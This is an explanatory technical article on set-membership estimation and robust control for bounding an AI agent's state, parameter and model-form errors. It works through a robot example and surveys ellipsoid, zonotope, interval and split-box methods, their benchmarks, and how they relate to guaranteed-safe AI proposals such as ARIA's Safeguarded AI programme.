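# Bounding an agent's belief errors with set-valued estimation from robust control

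## The problem and the basic ideas

Set-valued estimation is a family of methods from control theory for finding the possible values of an unseen quantity. A set-valued estimator returns a region of values, where an ordinary estimator returns a single best guess. The true value provably lies inside that region as long as disturbances and sensor errors stay within limits the designer assumed. Robust control, the branch of control theory for machines whose behaviour engineers know only approximately, uses such regions to choose actions that are safe for every value inside them. The methods date from the 1960s and grew out of radar tracking. They are relevant to artificial intelligence because many AI agents now act on a model of their surroundings that they learned from data, and that model can be wrong.

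### An agent and its world model

An agent is any system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and picks an action. The state, written x(t) at time step t, consists of the quantities that, with the agent's actions and outside disturbances, determine what happens next. For a car these would include position and speed. Two equations describe the situation:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) + w(t)

y(t) = g(x(t)) + v(t)

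Here u(t) is the action, f is the rule that maps the current state and action to the next state, and w(t) is the disturbance, which covers gusts, bumps and any other outside effect on the state. The agent observes x(t) only through a sensor reading y(t), where g gives the reading a perfect sensor would return and v(t) is the sensor's error.

The agent's world model is its learned description of f and g. In current systems it is usually a neural network that computes an internal state from past observations and actions, then predicts what would follow each possible action. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of how such models fail, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) caution against equating this internal state with the physical state. The internal state summarizes the agent's history, and training shapes what the summary keeps. Two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but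 differ in a variable that determines which action is safe.

Take a robot that moves along a line towards a wall at position 3.0. It is safe as long as its position p does not exceed 3.0. Its motion follows

p(t+1) = p(t) + θu(t) + w(t), with |w(t)| at most 0.1,

and its position sensor returns y(t) = p(t) + v(t), with |v(t)| at most 0.2. The number θ (theta) is the distance the robot travels per unit of command. It depends on the wheels, the battery and the floor, and the agent has to learn it.

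### Three kinds of belief error

A belief error is a difference between what the agent believes and what is true. The robot can have three kinds of belief error.

An agent can be wrong about its state, for example by believing it is at position 2.0 when it is at 2.2. It can also be wrong about a parameter. If it believes θ is 1.0 when θ is 1.2, every command moves the robot a fifth further than planned. This movement error recurs at every step and grows with the size of the command.

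The model can also have the wrong form, so that no value of θ makes the equation true. Suppose the robot has momentum, and after each step coasts for half the distance it has just covered. The state should then include the robot's speed, but the model leaves it out. After a step of 0.8, the robot moves another 0.4 even if the next command is zero. That is four times the largest disturbance the model allows, and adjusting θ does not help, because θ multiplies the command, which is zero.

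These errors need different repairs, so it helps to treat them separately. Wang and colleagues also distinguish errors in the internal state from errors in the predicted dynamics, and trace how each affects decisions. In their hypothetical example, a robot approaches an obstacle hidden behind something else. The internal state loses the obstacle's location, so the model predicts a clear path and the planner picks it. A delay in execution then leaves too little time to stop. This could happen even if the robot's model of its own motion were flawless.

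A single best guess doesn't show the possible sources of error. Suppose a robot believes that its position is 1.0 and that θ is 1.0. It commands a move of 1.0 and expects to arrive at 2.0, but its sensor reads 2.3. Its beliefs and its equation may all be correct, since a disturbance of 0.1 and a sensor error of 0.2 would account for the difference exactly. But the robot may also have started from 1.2, or θ may be 1.3, or the robot may still have been coasting from the previous command. If it keeps only one estimate of its position, it will shift that estimate to somewhere between 2.0 and 2.3. The shift is the same in every case, and the new estimate doesn't record how far off the position, θ or the equation might be. Probabilistic estimators do keep a measure of spread alongside the guess, but that measure is only as good as the probability distributions used to compute it.

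Planning makes model errors more harmful because a planner compares many possible courses of action and takes the one with the best predicted outcome. Wang and colleagues point out that this optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. A model that is accurate on average can therefore still be wrong about the very plans the agent adopts. Suppose the robot's task is to stop as close to the wall as possible. With a reading of 2.0 and θ equal to 1.0, an agent that trusts its best guess would choose a command of 1.0 and expect to stop at 3.0. If the robot is actually at 2.2 and the disturbance adds 0.1, the same command would put its stopping point at 3.3, beyond the wall.

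### Sets in place of guesses

In the alternative approach, the designer assumes only a limit on the size of a disturbance or sensor error, which is then called unknown but bounded. The designer assumes no probability distribution, so the error may be random, constant, or chosen by an opponent who wants the agent to fail.

An error bound alone gives information about the robot's position. If the sensor reads 2.0 and errs by at most 0.2, the robot is between 1.8 and 2.2. Set-membership estimation generalizes this step. It keeps every state or parameter value consistent with the data and the assumed error bounds, and discards the rest. To combine many readings with a model of the motion, an algorithm applies the same principle by alternating prediction with intersection.

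A set is sound if there is a proof that it contains the truth whenever the stated assumptions hold. The interval from 1.8 to 2.2 is sound under the assumption that the sensor errs by at most 0.2. If the sensor can in fact err by 0.5, the proof is still valid, but the robot may be outside the interval. Estimates that use the motion equation also assume that the equation is correct, which makes errors of form harder to handle. A wide enough set can allow for errors in the state or θ, but a missing speed variable invalidates the calculation that produced the set.

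Soundness on its own is cheap. The interval from −100 to 100 is sound as well, and so is the whole line, for which nobody needs a sensor. What a loose set costs becomes clear when the agent has to act. Suppose θ is known to be 1.0. A command u is certainly safe if the highest position in the set, plus u, plus the largest disturbance of 0.1, comes to no more than 3.0:

| Set of possible positions | Largest command that is certainly safe |
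|---|---|
| 1.8 to 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 to 3.0 | −0.1 (the robot must back away) |
| the whole line | none |

With the whole line as its set, the agent cannot certify even standing still.

Conservatism is the extra size of a sound set beyond what the data and assumptions require, and the resulting loss of permitted actions. For example, using the interval from 1.5 to 2.5 after a reading of 2.0 adds 0.3 of unnecessary width at each end and lowers the largest permitted command by 0.3. Without that extra width, the largest permitted command is 0.7, which is still below the 1.0 based on the best guess. This remaining difference does not count as conservatism, because the robot might be at 2.2 and a better calculation cannot rule that out. Reducing it would take a better sensor or a steadier floor.

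So the hard part is to keep the set small, at a computational cost the agent can afford, without giving up the proof.

### Origins in target tracking

The approach came from a problem in which probabilities made little sense. Johansen (1966), in *Solution of a linear mean square estimation problem*, considered a signal with no known statistics, only a limit on its second derivative (acceleration, if the signal is a position). The sensor noise was still random. One motive was the radar tracking of an evasive vehicle controlled by an intelligent adversary. A pilot evading pursuit does not draw manoeuvres from a probability distribution, but the aircraft's acceleration is limited.

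An evasive target also motivated *Recursive state estimation* (Schweppe, 1968), which dropped statistics for the sensor errors too and made the estimate a set. The best estimate is then the smallest calculable set that contains the true state. Because calculating that set is usually impractical, Schweppe used an ellipsoid instead, a stretched sphere fully described by a centre and a matrix. The algorithm updates the ellipsoid over time so that it always contains the true state. Schweppe acknowledged that nobody had yet evaluated how well the algorithm performed.

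Later that year, Witsenhausen (1968), in *Sets of possible states of linear systems given perturbed observations*, described the exact set of states of a linear system that are compatible with the outputs so far. Each new set is derived from the previous set and the newest output. The set has a role like that of the posterior distribution (the probabilities after seeing the data) in statistics. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) credited Witsenhausen with taking the approach first, as part of a more general problem, and Schweppe with the ellipsoid algorithm.

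Bertsekas and Rhodes showed that the difficulty depends on how the designer limits the errors. If the limit is on the total "energy" of the initial error, the disturbances and the sensor errors, summed over the whole run, the exact set is an ellipsoid. Its centre obeys the same equations as the Kalman filter, the standard estimator for random noise. The more practical assumption limits each error at each instant, as with the robot's 0.1 and 0.2, but then the exact set is not an ellipsoid, and in general no short list of numbers describes it. The robot's set is simple only because the robot moves on a line, which makes the set an interval with two ends. For the general case, Bertsekas and Rhodes computed an ellipsoid that encloses the exact set. The result is sound but somewhat conservative, and most later methods make the same trade with other shapes.

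### Acting safely for every member of the set

Bertsekas and Rhodes also studied how to choose actions, in the same year as their work on estimation. In *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes* (1971), they asked when a controller can keep the state inside a "tube", meaning one allowed region for each time step, under the worst possible combination of disturbances. They recommended the approach when a system must meet its tolerances with certainty, or when bounds are easier to obtain than probabilities.

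Their calculation runs backwards from the last step. It first shrinks the allowed region to the states that no disturbance can push outside the original region. It then finds every state from which some available action leads into the shrunken region, keeps those that also lie in the allowed region one step earlier, and repeats with the states it kept. For the robot, "at most 3.0" shrinks to "at most 2.9", and the agent needs a command that brings p + θu to 2.9 or below. The controller can stay in the tube under any disturbances if it starts from a state that remains at the end of the calculation. From any other state, an adversary who picks the disturbances can force a violation.

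That result is exact when the controller measures the state perfectly. For imperfect measurements, Bertsekas and Rhodes could give only sufficient conditions for safety, which may be stricter than necessary, and they based these on their set-valued estimator. The estimator supplies the set of possible states, and the controller looks for an action that works for every state in it. The safe commands in the table above were calculated this way. The same method applies to uncertain parameters. If θ might be as high as 1.2, the largest safe command after a reading of 2.0 falls from 0.7 to about 0.58, because the command has to be safe for the most responsive robot the agent could be driving.

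A long-standing criticism of worst-case design is that the agent continually gives up performance to guard against a case that may almost never happen. How much it gives up depends largely on how tight the sets are.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Much of the interest in such bounds within AI safety comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024). The paper proposes that AI systems should carry quantitative safety guarantees, especially if they are highly autonomous or used in safety-critical settings. Such a guarantee needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. It also needs a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

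The last phrase is the proposal's weak point, because even a perfect proof about a robot without momentum gives no protection when the real robot coasts. Wang and colleagues point out that, in general, a formal guarantee applies only under its assumptions about the state, the dynamics and the disturbances. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this and ask for a sound world model, meaning one that over-approximates so that it allows for at least everything the real world could do. They also want the model to accommodate Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that nobody can attach probabilities to. An unknown-but-bounded disturbance is about the simplest example.

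The proposal answers the objection that the world is too complex to model by having the model describe a set of possible behaviours, which need only include the real one. This is logically correct, but it mostly shifts the difficulty to choosing and justifying the set. The more a model leaves out, the larger its sets must be, and if a set is large enough, no action can be certified. Someone must also argue, from physics or from data, that the real behaviour lies inside the set. Set-membership methods matter here because they make that argument explicit for systems simple enough to allow it.

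It is still unclear how far this approach can be extended. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its research directions, but says that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct". A position paper, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), argues that agents should learn models that can be formally analyzed from the start, and cites early work in which the learned abstraction's error can be measured.

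The largest practical attempt, Safeguarded AI, has changed course. It is a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, and Dalrymple was its first director. In November 2025, Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that the agency had abandoned a competition to fund specialised machine-learning work because general AI models were improving so fast that they would soon provide many of the needed abilities anyway. Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million moved from that work to mathematical tools. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on "gatekeepers" less likely than before. Gatekeepers are frameworks that would let powerful AI act only through a verified check, similar to the shields that block an agent's uncertified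 actions.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now puts cybersecurity first. According to the programme page, eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million, and ARIA dropped a planned second call for applications that control physical systems, though the existing ones will run to their scheduled end. The programme closes at the end of 2027. ARIA's stated reasons concern the speed of AI progress and the prospects for adoption, and do not include a finding that sound world models are impossible. However, the programme has not shown that anyone can build one for a complicated physical setting.

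In the new thesis, Ammann plans run-time monitoring that is very close to set-membership estimation. It checks whether incoming observations are consistent with the mathematical model of the environment. For the robot, this check takes a few additions. A reading of 2.0 means the robot is between 1.8 and 2.2. After a command of zero, it must be between 1.7 and 2.3, so the next reading must fall between 1.5 and 2.5. If the sensor returns 2.6, one of the bounds or the equation is wrong.

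## Bounding the present state by prediction and intersection

The check on incoming readings becomes an estimator if the agent also keeps the positions consistent with both the model and the sensor reading. Control theorists call this a set-membership filter. We assume for now that the agent knows f and g exactly, so only its state is uncertain.

### The recursion

Let X(t) be the set of possible states at step t, W the set of admissible disturbances and V the set of admissible sensor errors. Prediction pushes every state in the current set through the model and adds every admissible disturbance:

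P(t+1) = { f(x, u(t)) + w : x in X(t), w in W }

Correction then keeps the predicted states that could have produced the new reading:

X(t+1) = { x in P(t+1) : y(t+1) − g(x) in V }

*Guaranteed recursive non-linear state bounding using interval analysis* (Kieffer, Jaulin and Walter, 2002) proves by induction that the true state x(t) always lies in the set X(t). The initial state x(0) lies in X(0) by assumption. If x(t) lies in X(t), then x(t+1) lies in P(t+1), because the actual disturbance lies in W. The correction keeps x(t+1), because the actual sensor error, y(t+1) − g(x(t+1)), lies in V. Therefore x(t+1) lies in X(t+1).

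The set is also as small as it can be. Every point in X(t+1) comes from a point in X(t) through an admissible disturbance and fits the reading with an admissible error. Some admissible history therefore leads to that point, so the agent cannot rule it out.

The induction still works if an algorithm replaces P(t+1) or X(t+1) with any set that contains it, however crude the approximation. All practical methods depend on this.

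Suppose θ = 1 and the robot starts somewhere in [0, 1]. A command of 0.5 moves the interval to [0.5, 1.5], and the disturbance widens it to [0.4, 1.6]. A sensor reading of 1.3 is consistent with positions from 1.1 to 1.5, which all lie within the predicted interval, so the new set is [1.1, 1.5]. After a second command of 0.5, the predicted interval is [1.5, 2.1]. A reading of 2.0 is consistent with [1.8, 2.2], so the overlap is [1.8, 2.1]. The overlap is 0.3 wide, compared with 0.6 for the prediction and 0.4 for the sensor. Using the overlap instead of the sensor alone raises the largest command that is certainly safe from 0.7 to 0.8.

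The size of the gain depends on where the reading falls. A second reading of 1.8, in the middle of the prediction, would have left [1.6, 2.0], which is no better than the sensor alone. A reading of 2.3 would have pinned the robot to 2.1 exactly, because only the highest predicted position and the largest sensor error can explain it. (A reading of 2.4 would leave no position at all, so one of the assumptions would have to be false.)

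When the state has more than one variable, the set of possible states has a shape as well as a size. The state of the robot that coasts for half the distance it has just covered consists of its position p and the distance d it covered in the last step. If two successive readings are 2.0 and 2.5, the robot was between 1.8 and 2.2 and is now between 2.3 and 2.7. The filter can therefore bound d between 0.1 and 0.9, even though the robot has no sensor for it. But some pairs of p and d within those limits are impossible. If p were 2.7 and d were 0.1, the robot would have been at 2.6 a step earlier, which the first reading rules out. The possible pairs fill a parallelogram with half the area of the rectangle defined by those limits.

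### Why exact sets become unmanageable

If a linear system starts from a polytope (a bounded region with flat faces) and its disturbances and sensor errors also range over polytopes, every exact set is a polytope. Its description tends to grow, however, because each reading can add two faces per sensor and adding the disturbances can create more.

A computer can store a polytope as a list of faces or a list of corners. With a list of faces, intersection is trivial because the algorithm only appends the new faces, but adding two such sets takes on the order of 2ⁿ operations for n state variables. A list of corners doesn't avoid this exponential growth, since even a box has 2ⁿ corners. *Comparison of Guaranteed State Estimators for Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (Althoff and Rath, 2021) calls the sum of two polytopes computationally infeasible at n = 20.

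Practical filters therefore keep to one family of simpler shapes, as Bertsekas and Rhodes did with ellipsoids.

### Set shapes and their costs

For a linear system, estimation mainly uses three operations. Prediction uses a linear map (multiplying every state by a matrix) and a Minkowski sum (adding every point of one set to every point of another). Correction intersects the predicted set with the set of states that fit the reading. For a single sensor with a bounded error, these states form a strip between two parallel planes. The table draws on Althoff and Rath for how much computation each operation takes, and on the basic geometry of boxes. "Enclosed" means that the result no longer belongs to the family, so the algorithm has to put a larger shape from the family around it.

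| Shape | Linear map | Sum | Intersection with a strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | enclosed | exact, about n operations | exact if the sensor reads a single state variable, otherwise enclosed |
| Ellipsoid | exact, about n³ | enclosed | enclosed |
| Zonotope | exact, about n³ | exact, about n | enclosed |
| Constrained zonotope | exact | exact | exact |
| Polytope (list of faces) | exact, about n³ if the map is invertible | exact, about 2ⁿ | exact, almost free |

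For 30 state variables, n³ is 27,000 and 2ⁿ is about a billion.

A zonotope consists of all points c + ξ₁g₁ + … + ξᵣgᵣ, where c is its centre, the vectors g are its generators, and each weight ξ ranges from −1 to 1. The coasting robot's parallelogram is a zonotope with centre (2.5, 0.5) and generators (0.2, 0.2) and (0, 0.2). The first generator represents the error in the later reading, which shifts p and d together. The second represents the error in the earlier reading, which shifts only d. Unlike a box, a zonotope can therefore record that two uncertainties have a common cause.

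To apply a matrix to a zonotope, the algorithm multiplies the centre and each generator by it. To add two zonotopes, it adds the centres and joins the lists of generators. *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) notes that repeated sums take more and more computation because the list keeps growing. If a system has 30 variables and a separate disturbance on each, the zonotope gains 30 generators per step, or 3,000 in a hundred steps. Algorithms keep the list short by enclosing the zonotope in another with fewer generators. This loosens the bounds somewhat, but Althoff and Rath found that the choice of reduction technique changed the bounds on measured variables by less than 18%.

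Intersection is the weak point of zonotopes, and there is a neat way around it. Suppose the sensor reads y = Cx + v, where C is a row of numbers. Since y − Cx − v is zero for the true state and the true error, one can multiply it by any vector λ and add it to x without changing anything:

x = x + λ(y − Cx − v) = (I − λC)x + λy − λv

Here I is the identity matrix. Replacing x on the right with the predicted zonotope and v with its full range gives a zonotope that contains the true state for every choice of λ. The algorithm picks a λ that makes this zonotope small. The vector λ has the same role as the gain in a Kalman filter.

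In the robot's second step, the formula gives an interval wider than the exact overlap, [1.8, 2.1], for every value of λ. With λ = 0 it returns the prediction, [1.5, 2.1], and with λ = 1 it returns the sensor's interval, [1.8, 2.2]. A λ of 0.5 gives [1.65, 2.15].

Constrained zonotopes fix this by adding linear equations that the weights must satisfy. Each reading adds a weight for the sensor's error and an equation requiring the state plus the error to match the reading. *Set-based Optimal, Robust, and Resilient Control with Applications to Autonomous Precision Landing* (2025) notes that constrained zonotopes can describe every polytope, and that all three operations take polynomial time. Their disadvantage is that numbers the agent needs, such as the highest position in the set, are harder to compute. With an ordinary zonotope, the agent sums the absolute values of one row of generator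 entries and adds the total to the centre. With a constrained zonotope, it has to solve an optimisation problem, because the equations exclude some combinations of weights.

### The wrapping effect

Boxes require the least computation of any shape, but enclosing the result in a new box at every step can make the bound far too large. Suppose a robot records an obstacle's position in coordinates fixed to its own body, knows that position to within a square, and turns by 45 degrees at each step. In the robot's coordinates, the square rotates without changing size, but the smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide. If the algorithm starts the next step from that box, the width grows by the same factor again. After ten turns the box is 32 times as wide as the original square, so an uncertainty of 0.2 metres has become 6.4 metres. *Offline and Online Use of Interval and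 Set-Based Approaches* (Rauh, Lahme and colleagues, 2025) uses this 45-degree rotation to illustrate the problem, which is known as the wrapping effect.

Splitting a rotation into smaller turns does not reduce the growth in width. According to *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026), a turn by an angle φ multiplies the width by |cos φ| + |sin φ|. Two turns of 45 degrees therefore double the width, and ninety turns of one degree, which add up to the same quarter turn, multiply it by about 4.7.

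Wrapping can also make a stable system look unstable. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022) studies a signal-processing filter whose output depends on its two previous outputs and on slightly uncertain inputs. The true output settles near 14, but the computed interval was 0.1 wide at step 1, 117 at step 10 and about 10³³ at step 100.

This happens because of how widths propagate. The filter multiplies its last output by 1.8 and the one before by −0.9. The two terms partly cancel in the output, but the uncertainty in each adds to the width whatever the term's sign, so the widths follow the matrix of absolute values. In the long run, the true matrix shrinks a vector to about 0.95 times its size at each step, whereas the matrix of absolute values enlarges it about 2.2 times.

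Zonotopes avoid the wrapping effect under linear maps because the image of a zonotope is exactly another zonotope. *Certified Zonotopic Reachability Analysis for Trajectory Tracking on Lie Groups* (2026) relies on this property to bound tracking errors. For boxes, if the same matrix applies at every step, Rauh and colleagues recommend multiplying the matrices together first and applying the product once to the initial box. This does not carry over to nonlinear models in general. Lohner's method expresses the box in a coordinate system that the algorithm rotates at each step. Revol estimates that this takes about n³ operations per step, compared with n² for plain boxes.

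Sensor readings also limit wrapping, because each correction shrinks the box. They limit it most reliably for variables that a sensor measures directly.

### Nonlinear models

A nonlinear model bends the set and can split it into separate pieces. Kieffer and colleagues test their estimator on a bouncing ball. A sensor measures the ball's height every 0.1 seconds to within 0.1 metres, and the ball loses between 10% and 25% of its energy when it bounces. One second after the start, the ball may or may not have hit the floor, so the set of possible states includes both upward and downward velocities. An estimator that kept only one convex shape would have to include all the states in between.

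Most methods replace the model locally with a straight-line approximation and bound the approximation error. Take f(x) = x² on the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, where the true range is 0.25 to 2.25. The tangent at the centre, 2x − 1, runs from 0 to 2. The remainder, (x − 1)², is between 0 and 0.25, and the algorithm adds it as if it were another disturbance, which gives 0 to 2.25. The mean-value method instead takes the value at the centre and adds the range of slopes times the range of offsets from the centre. The slope of x² is between 1 and 3 here, so the result is 1 ± 1.5, or −0.5 to 2.5. This is looser in this example, but the method needs only first derivatives.

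In both methods, the excess grows with the square of the interval's width. On the interval from 0.9 to 1.1, the tangent method overestimates the width of the range by 0.01 and the mean-value method by 0.04. On the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, which is five times as wide, the figures are 25 times as large, 0.25 and 1. A wide set therefore produces a large approximation error, which makes the next set wider still. *Guaranteed State Estimation in CORA 2021* (Althoff, 2021), a paper on a software toolbox for set computations, warns that estimators which linearise on the fly can no longer guarantee that their sets converge. The sets remain sound, but they may grow until they are useless, so the paper proposes a fail-safe layer to take over if that happens.

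Given the same quadratic relation, one remedy is to split the set into small pieces, which Kieffer and colleagues do with interval set inversion. For the correction step, the algorithm takes a box of candidate states and computes an interval that contains every reading those states could produce. If the interval lies entirely within the range that the sensor's error allows, the algorithm keeps the box. If the two do not overlap, it discards the box. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and tests each half, until the undecided boxes are narrower than a chosen limit. It keeps those boxes because they may contain the true state. For prediction, it cuts the current set into small boxes, runs each one through the model and merges the results.

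Kieffer and colleagues prove that, under mild smoothness conditions on f and g, this method approximates the exact set as closely as desired if the limit is small enough. It also handles sets made of several separate pieces. They say its main limitation is that complexity explodes as the number of state variables grows. With ten divisions per variable, the bouncing ball's two variables give 100 boxes, while a system with 30 variables gives 10³⁰.

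Hybrid zonotopes can also represent separate pieces, because some of their weights are restricted to two values. *Moving Horizon Estimation of Hybrid Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2026) notes that they can represent any finite union of polytopes and are closed under sums, linear maps and intersections. But the number of pieces can double with each two-valued weight, so hybrid zonotopes do not remove the underlying difficulty.

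### How the methods compare on linear systems

Althoff and Rath compared 18 observers (control theory's term for state estimators) on a linear car model with six state variables. The simulated car makes a double lane change at 15 metres per second. Its sensors measure lateral acceleration, steering angle and lateral position every 10 milliseconds. The side slip angle, the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it travels, matters for planning safe movements, but the sensors do not measure it.

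Twelve of the 18 observers predict and intersect. Five others avoid intersection by building the λ correction into the prediction step. These five have the next set ready before the next reading arrives. An intersecting observer delivers its set late unless it predicts one more step, which takes about 0.1 milliseconds. The remaining one is an interval observer, which tracks a lower and an upper bound for each variable. The table shows a selection of the observers and gives widths as multiples of the narrowest that any of the 18 achieved. The yaw rate is the speed at which the car turns.

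| Observer | Average width over six variables | Width for yaw rate | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained zonotope, with intersection | 1.01 | 1.0 | 3.2 ms |
| Zonotope, with intersection | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.27 ms |
| Zonotope, without intersection | 7.8 | 32 | 0.47 ms |
| Interval observer | 9.0 | 37 | 0.25 ms |
| Ellipsoid, without intersection | 15 | 66 | 0.05 ms |

Constrained zonotopes were the most accurate, but extracting explicit bounds for the variables took another 492 milliseconds per step, almost fifty times the available time. For a controller that needs those bounds, the ordinary zonotope with intersection is the better choice. Methods that search for the zonotope of smallest volume were also too slow. One took 131 milliseconds per step, and Althoff and Rath could run another only on the smallest version of the car model, which has two variables.

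The interval observer did better on most variables than its overall average suggests, because the yaw rate raises that average. At a fixed speed, lateral acceleration determines the yaw rate, so an intersection can make full use of the acceleration reading, while observers that blend prediction and reading lose much of its information. On the other five variables, the interval observer's bounds averaged 3.4 times the narrowest, compared with 2.3 times for the zonotope with intersection.

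Even the narrowest bounds were not especially tight. The best observers bounded the car's lateral position to within about 9 centimetres either way, but its side slip angle only to within 0.139 radians, or about 8 degrees.

The ranking held on a larger system. Althoff simulated up to 30 connected water tanks, each draining into the next, with sensors on 21 of them. For the linearised version with 30 tanks, ellipsoids were on average 22 to 73 times as wide as the narrowest bounds. Most zonotope methods stayed below 2 and took under 3 milliseconds. The interval observer came to 1.95 in 1.3 milliseconds, so it was somewhat less accurate than most zonotopes but faster. (Althoff did not include constrained zonotopes in this comparison.)

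### How they compare on nonlinear systems

In *A Comparison of Set-Based Observers for Nonlinear Systems*, Holzinger and Althoff (2026) ran 14 observers for 100 steps on two nonlinear models. The first was the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system with two variables, only one of which the sensor measures. Its nonlinearity can be set to mild or strong. The second was the tank system with its true, nonlinear outflow. An observer failed if its computation broke down or its sets grew too large to continue.

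| System | Observers that lasted 100 steps | Smallest average width | Its time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator, mild | 14 of 14 | ellipsoid | 6.6 ms |
| Oscillator, strong | 10 of 14 | constrained zonotope | 25 ms |
| 6 tanks | 12 of 14 | constrained zonotope | 29 ms |
| 30 tanks | 3 of 14 | split boxes | 326 ms |

The ellipsoid gave loose bounds on the linear systems and the tightest bounds on the mild oscillator, but it failed on the strong one. With 30 tanks, several observers failed because of the feedback loop. Their sets grew until they included negative water levels, for which the outflow formula is undefined. Of the three that did not fail, one took 1.26 seconds per step, although a new reading arrived every half second.

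The split-box method was the most dependable. It cuts the current box into five slabs along each coordinate direction, runs each slab through the model separately, recombines the results and intersects them with the readings. Across the 30 tanks, the geometric mean width of its bounds was 0.31 metres. A single sensor reading leaves a width of 0.4 metres, and nine of the tanks have no sensor.

The good results for boxes are consistent with the wrapping effect because the tanks are a favourable case. A tank's next level rises with its own present level and with the level of the tank that feeds it. These dynamics involve no rotation and no cancellation from negative terms, so boxes lose far less precision than they do on Revol's filter.

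Holzinger and Althoff classify the split-box method as an interval method and conclude that such methods performed most robustly overall. Their comparison provides little evidence about interval observers in the strict sense, which don't use intersection, because all the interval methods they tested intersect their sets with the readings. They know of no pure interval observer for general nonlinear systems in discrete time.

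The first comparison also used the same compromise settings for all observers on a given system, which a later experiment suggests affected the results. *Divide and Discard* (Holzinger and Althoff, April 2026) tuned each observer separately. With 30 tanks, a constrained-zonotope method that had failed within 40 steps in the first comparison returned usable bounds, although it took 0.6 seconds per step.

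The April paper also introduces a method similar to Kieffer and colleagues' but with a cap on the number of boxes. At each step, the algorithm halves boxes along their widest side until it reaches the cap, pushes each box through the model with the mean-value method, shrinks it to fit the reading, and discards it if nothing remains. Halving loses no states, and the algorithm discards only boxes that are empty or lie inside another box, so the induction proof still applies. With a fixed cap and a fixed number of sensors, the amount of computation grows only with the square of the number of state variables.

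With a cap of about 250 boxes, this method was the fastest and gave the tightest bounds on both the strong oscillator and the 30 tanks. On the oscillator, it took 1.2 milliseconds per step, and the best competing method's bounds were 3.9 times as wide on average. On the tanks, it took 7.7 milliseconds per step, while the best competing method came within 25% of its average width but took 22 seconds per step. Three boxes were enough to beat every competing method on the oscillator, and using more than about a hundred brought little further gain.

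Holzinger and Althoff tested their method on only two kinds of system, so the size of its lead may not carry over to others. The lead also depends on readings precise enough to eliminate boxes. When they made the disturbances on the 30 tanks ten times as large and the sensor errors five times as large, readings eliminated fewer boxes and the tuning procedure set the cap at just three. The method still gave the tightest bounds, but they were about twice as wide as before.

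## Interval observers

An interval observer computes each new pair of lower and upper bounds directly from the previous pair and the latest sensor reading, without intersecting any sets. The difficult step is choosing how strongly the readings correct the bounds, which the designer does in advance.

### Origin in uncertain biological systems

Interval observers go back to *Interval observers for uncertain biological systems* (Gouzé, Rapaport and Hadj-Sadok, 2000), which applied them to a population with three life stages and to biological water treatment. A biologist may know the growth rate of bacteria in a treatment tank, or the pollution in the incoming water, only to within a range. The method computes intervals guaranteed to contain the unmeasured variables from these ranges and the available measurements.

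A one-variable example from Raïssi's lecture *Interval observers and fault tolerant control* (2017) shows the principle:

dx/dt = −x³ + d

Here dx/dt is the rate at which x changes, d is a disturbance between −1 and 1, and x starts between −2 and 2. Two simulations bound every possible path. One starts at −2 with d fixed at −1, and the other starts at 2 with d fixed at 1. If a path met the upper simulation, both would have the same x at that moment, so the path could rise no faster than the simulation and could not get above it. The simulations settle at −1 and 1.

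The same method works with several variables if an increase in one never reduces another. In a population where more young animals lead to more adults, and more adults to more young, one simulation with all the lowest values and one with all the highest values are enough to bound the population. But predators reduce the number of prey, so the upper bound for prey has to use the lower bound for predators.

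### Both bounds for a linear system

Suppose the model is linear and the agent knows its matrices:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t)

y(t) = Cx(t) + v(t)

The vectors w_max and v_max list the largest possible size of each disturbance and each sensor error. As the zonotope methods do with λ, one can add L(y − Cx − v), which is zero for the true state, to the first equation for any matrix L:

x(t+1) = (A − LC)x(t) + Bu(t) + Ly(t) + w(t) − Lv(t)

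The matrix L is the observer's gain. Write M for A − LC, and split M into two matrices that have no negative entries. M⁺ keeps the positive entries of M and has zeros elsewhere. M⁻ contains the sizes of the negative entries, so M = M⁺ − M⁻. The bounds then follow

hi(t+1) = M⁺hi(t) − M⁻lo(t) + Bu(t) + Ly(t) + w_max + |L|v_max

lo(t+1) = M⁺lo(t) − M⁻hi(t) + Bu(t) + Ly(t) − w_max − |L|v_max

where |L| is L with every entry replaced by its absolute value. A negative entry of M makes the upper bound depend on the lower one, just as the bound for prey depends on the bound for predators.

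To prove that the upper bound is correct, subtract the true state from it:

hi(t+1) − x(t+1) = M⁺(hi(t) − x(t)) + M⁻(x(t) − lo(t)) + (w_max − w(t)) + (|L|v_max + Lv(t))

If x(t) lies between the bounds, none of the four terms can be negative, so x(t+1) lies at or below hi(t+1). The argument for the lower bound is the same. Bounds that are correct at the start therefore stay correct for any gain. Khajenejad, Shoaib and Yong (2022) use this split in *Interval Observer Synthesis for Locally Lipschitz Nonlinear Dynamical Systems via Mixed-Monotone Decompositions* and call the result "correct by construction".

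Subtracting the lower bound from the upper one gives the width e:

e(t+1) = |M|e(t) + 2w_max + 2|L|v_max

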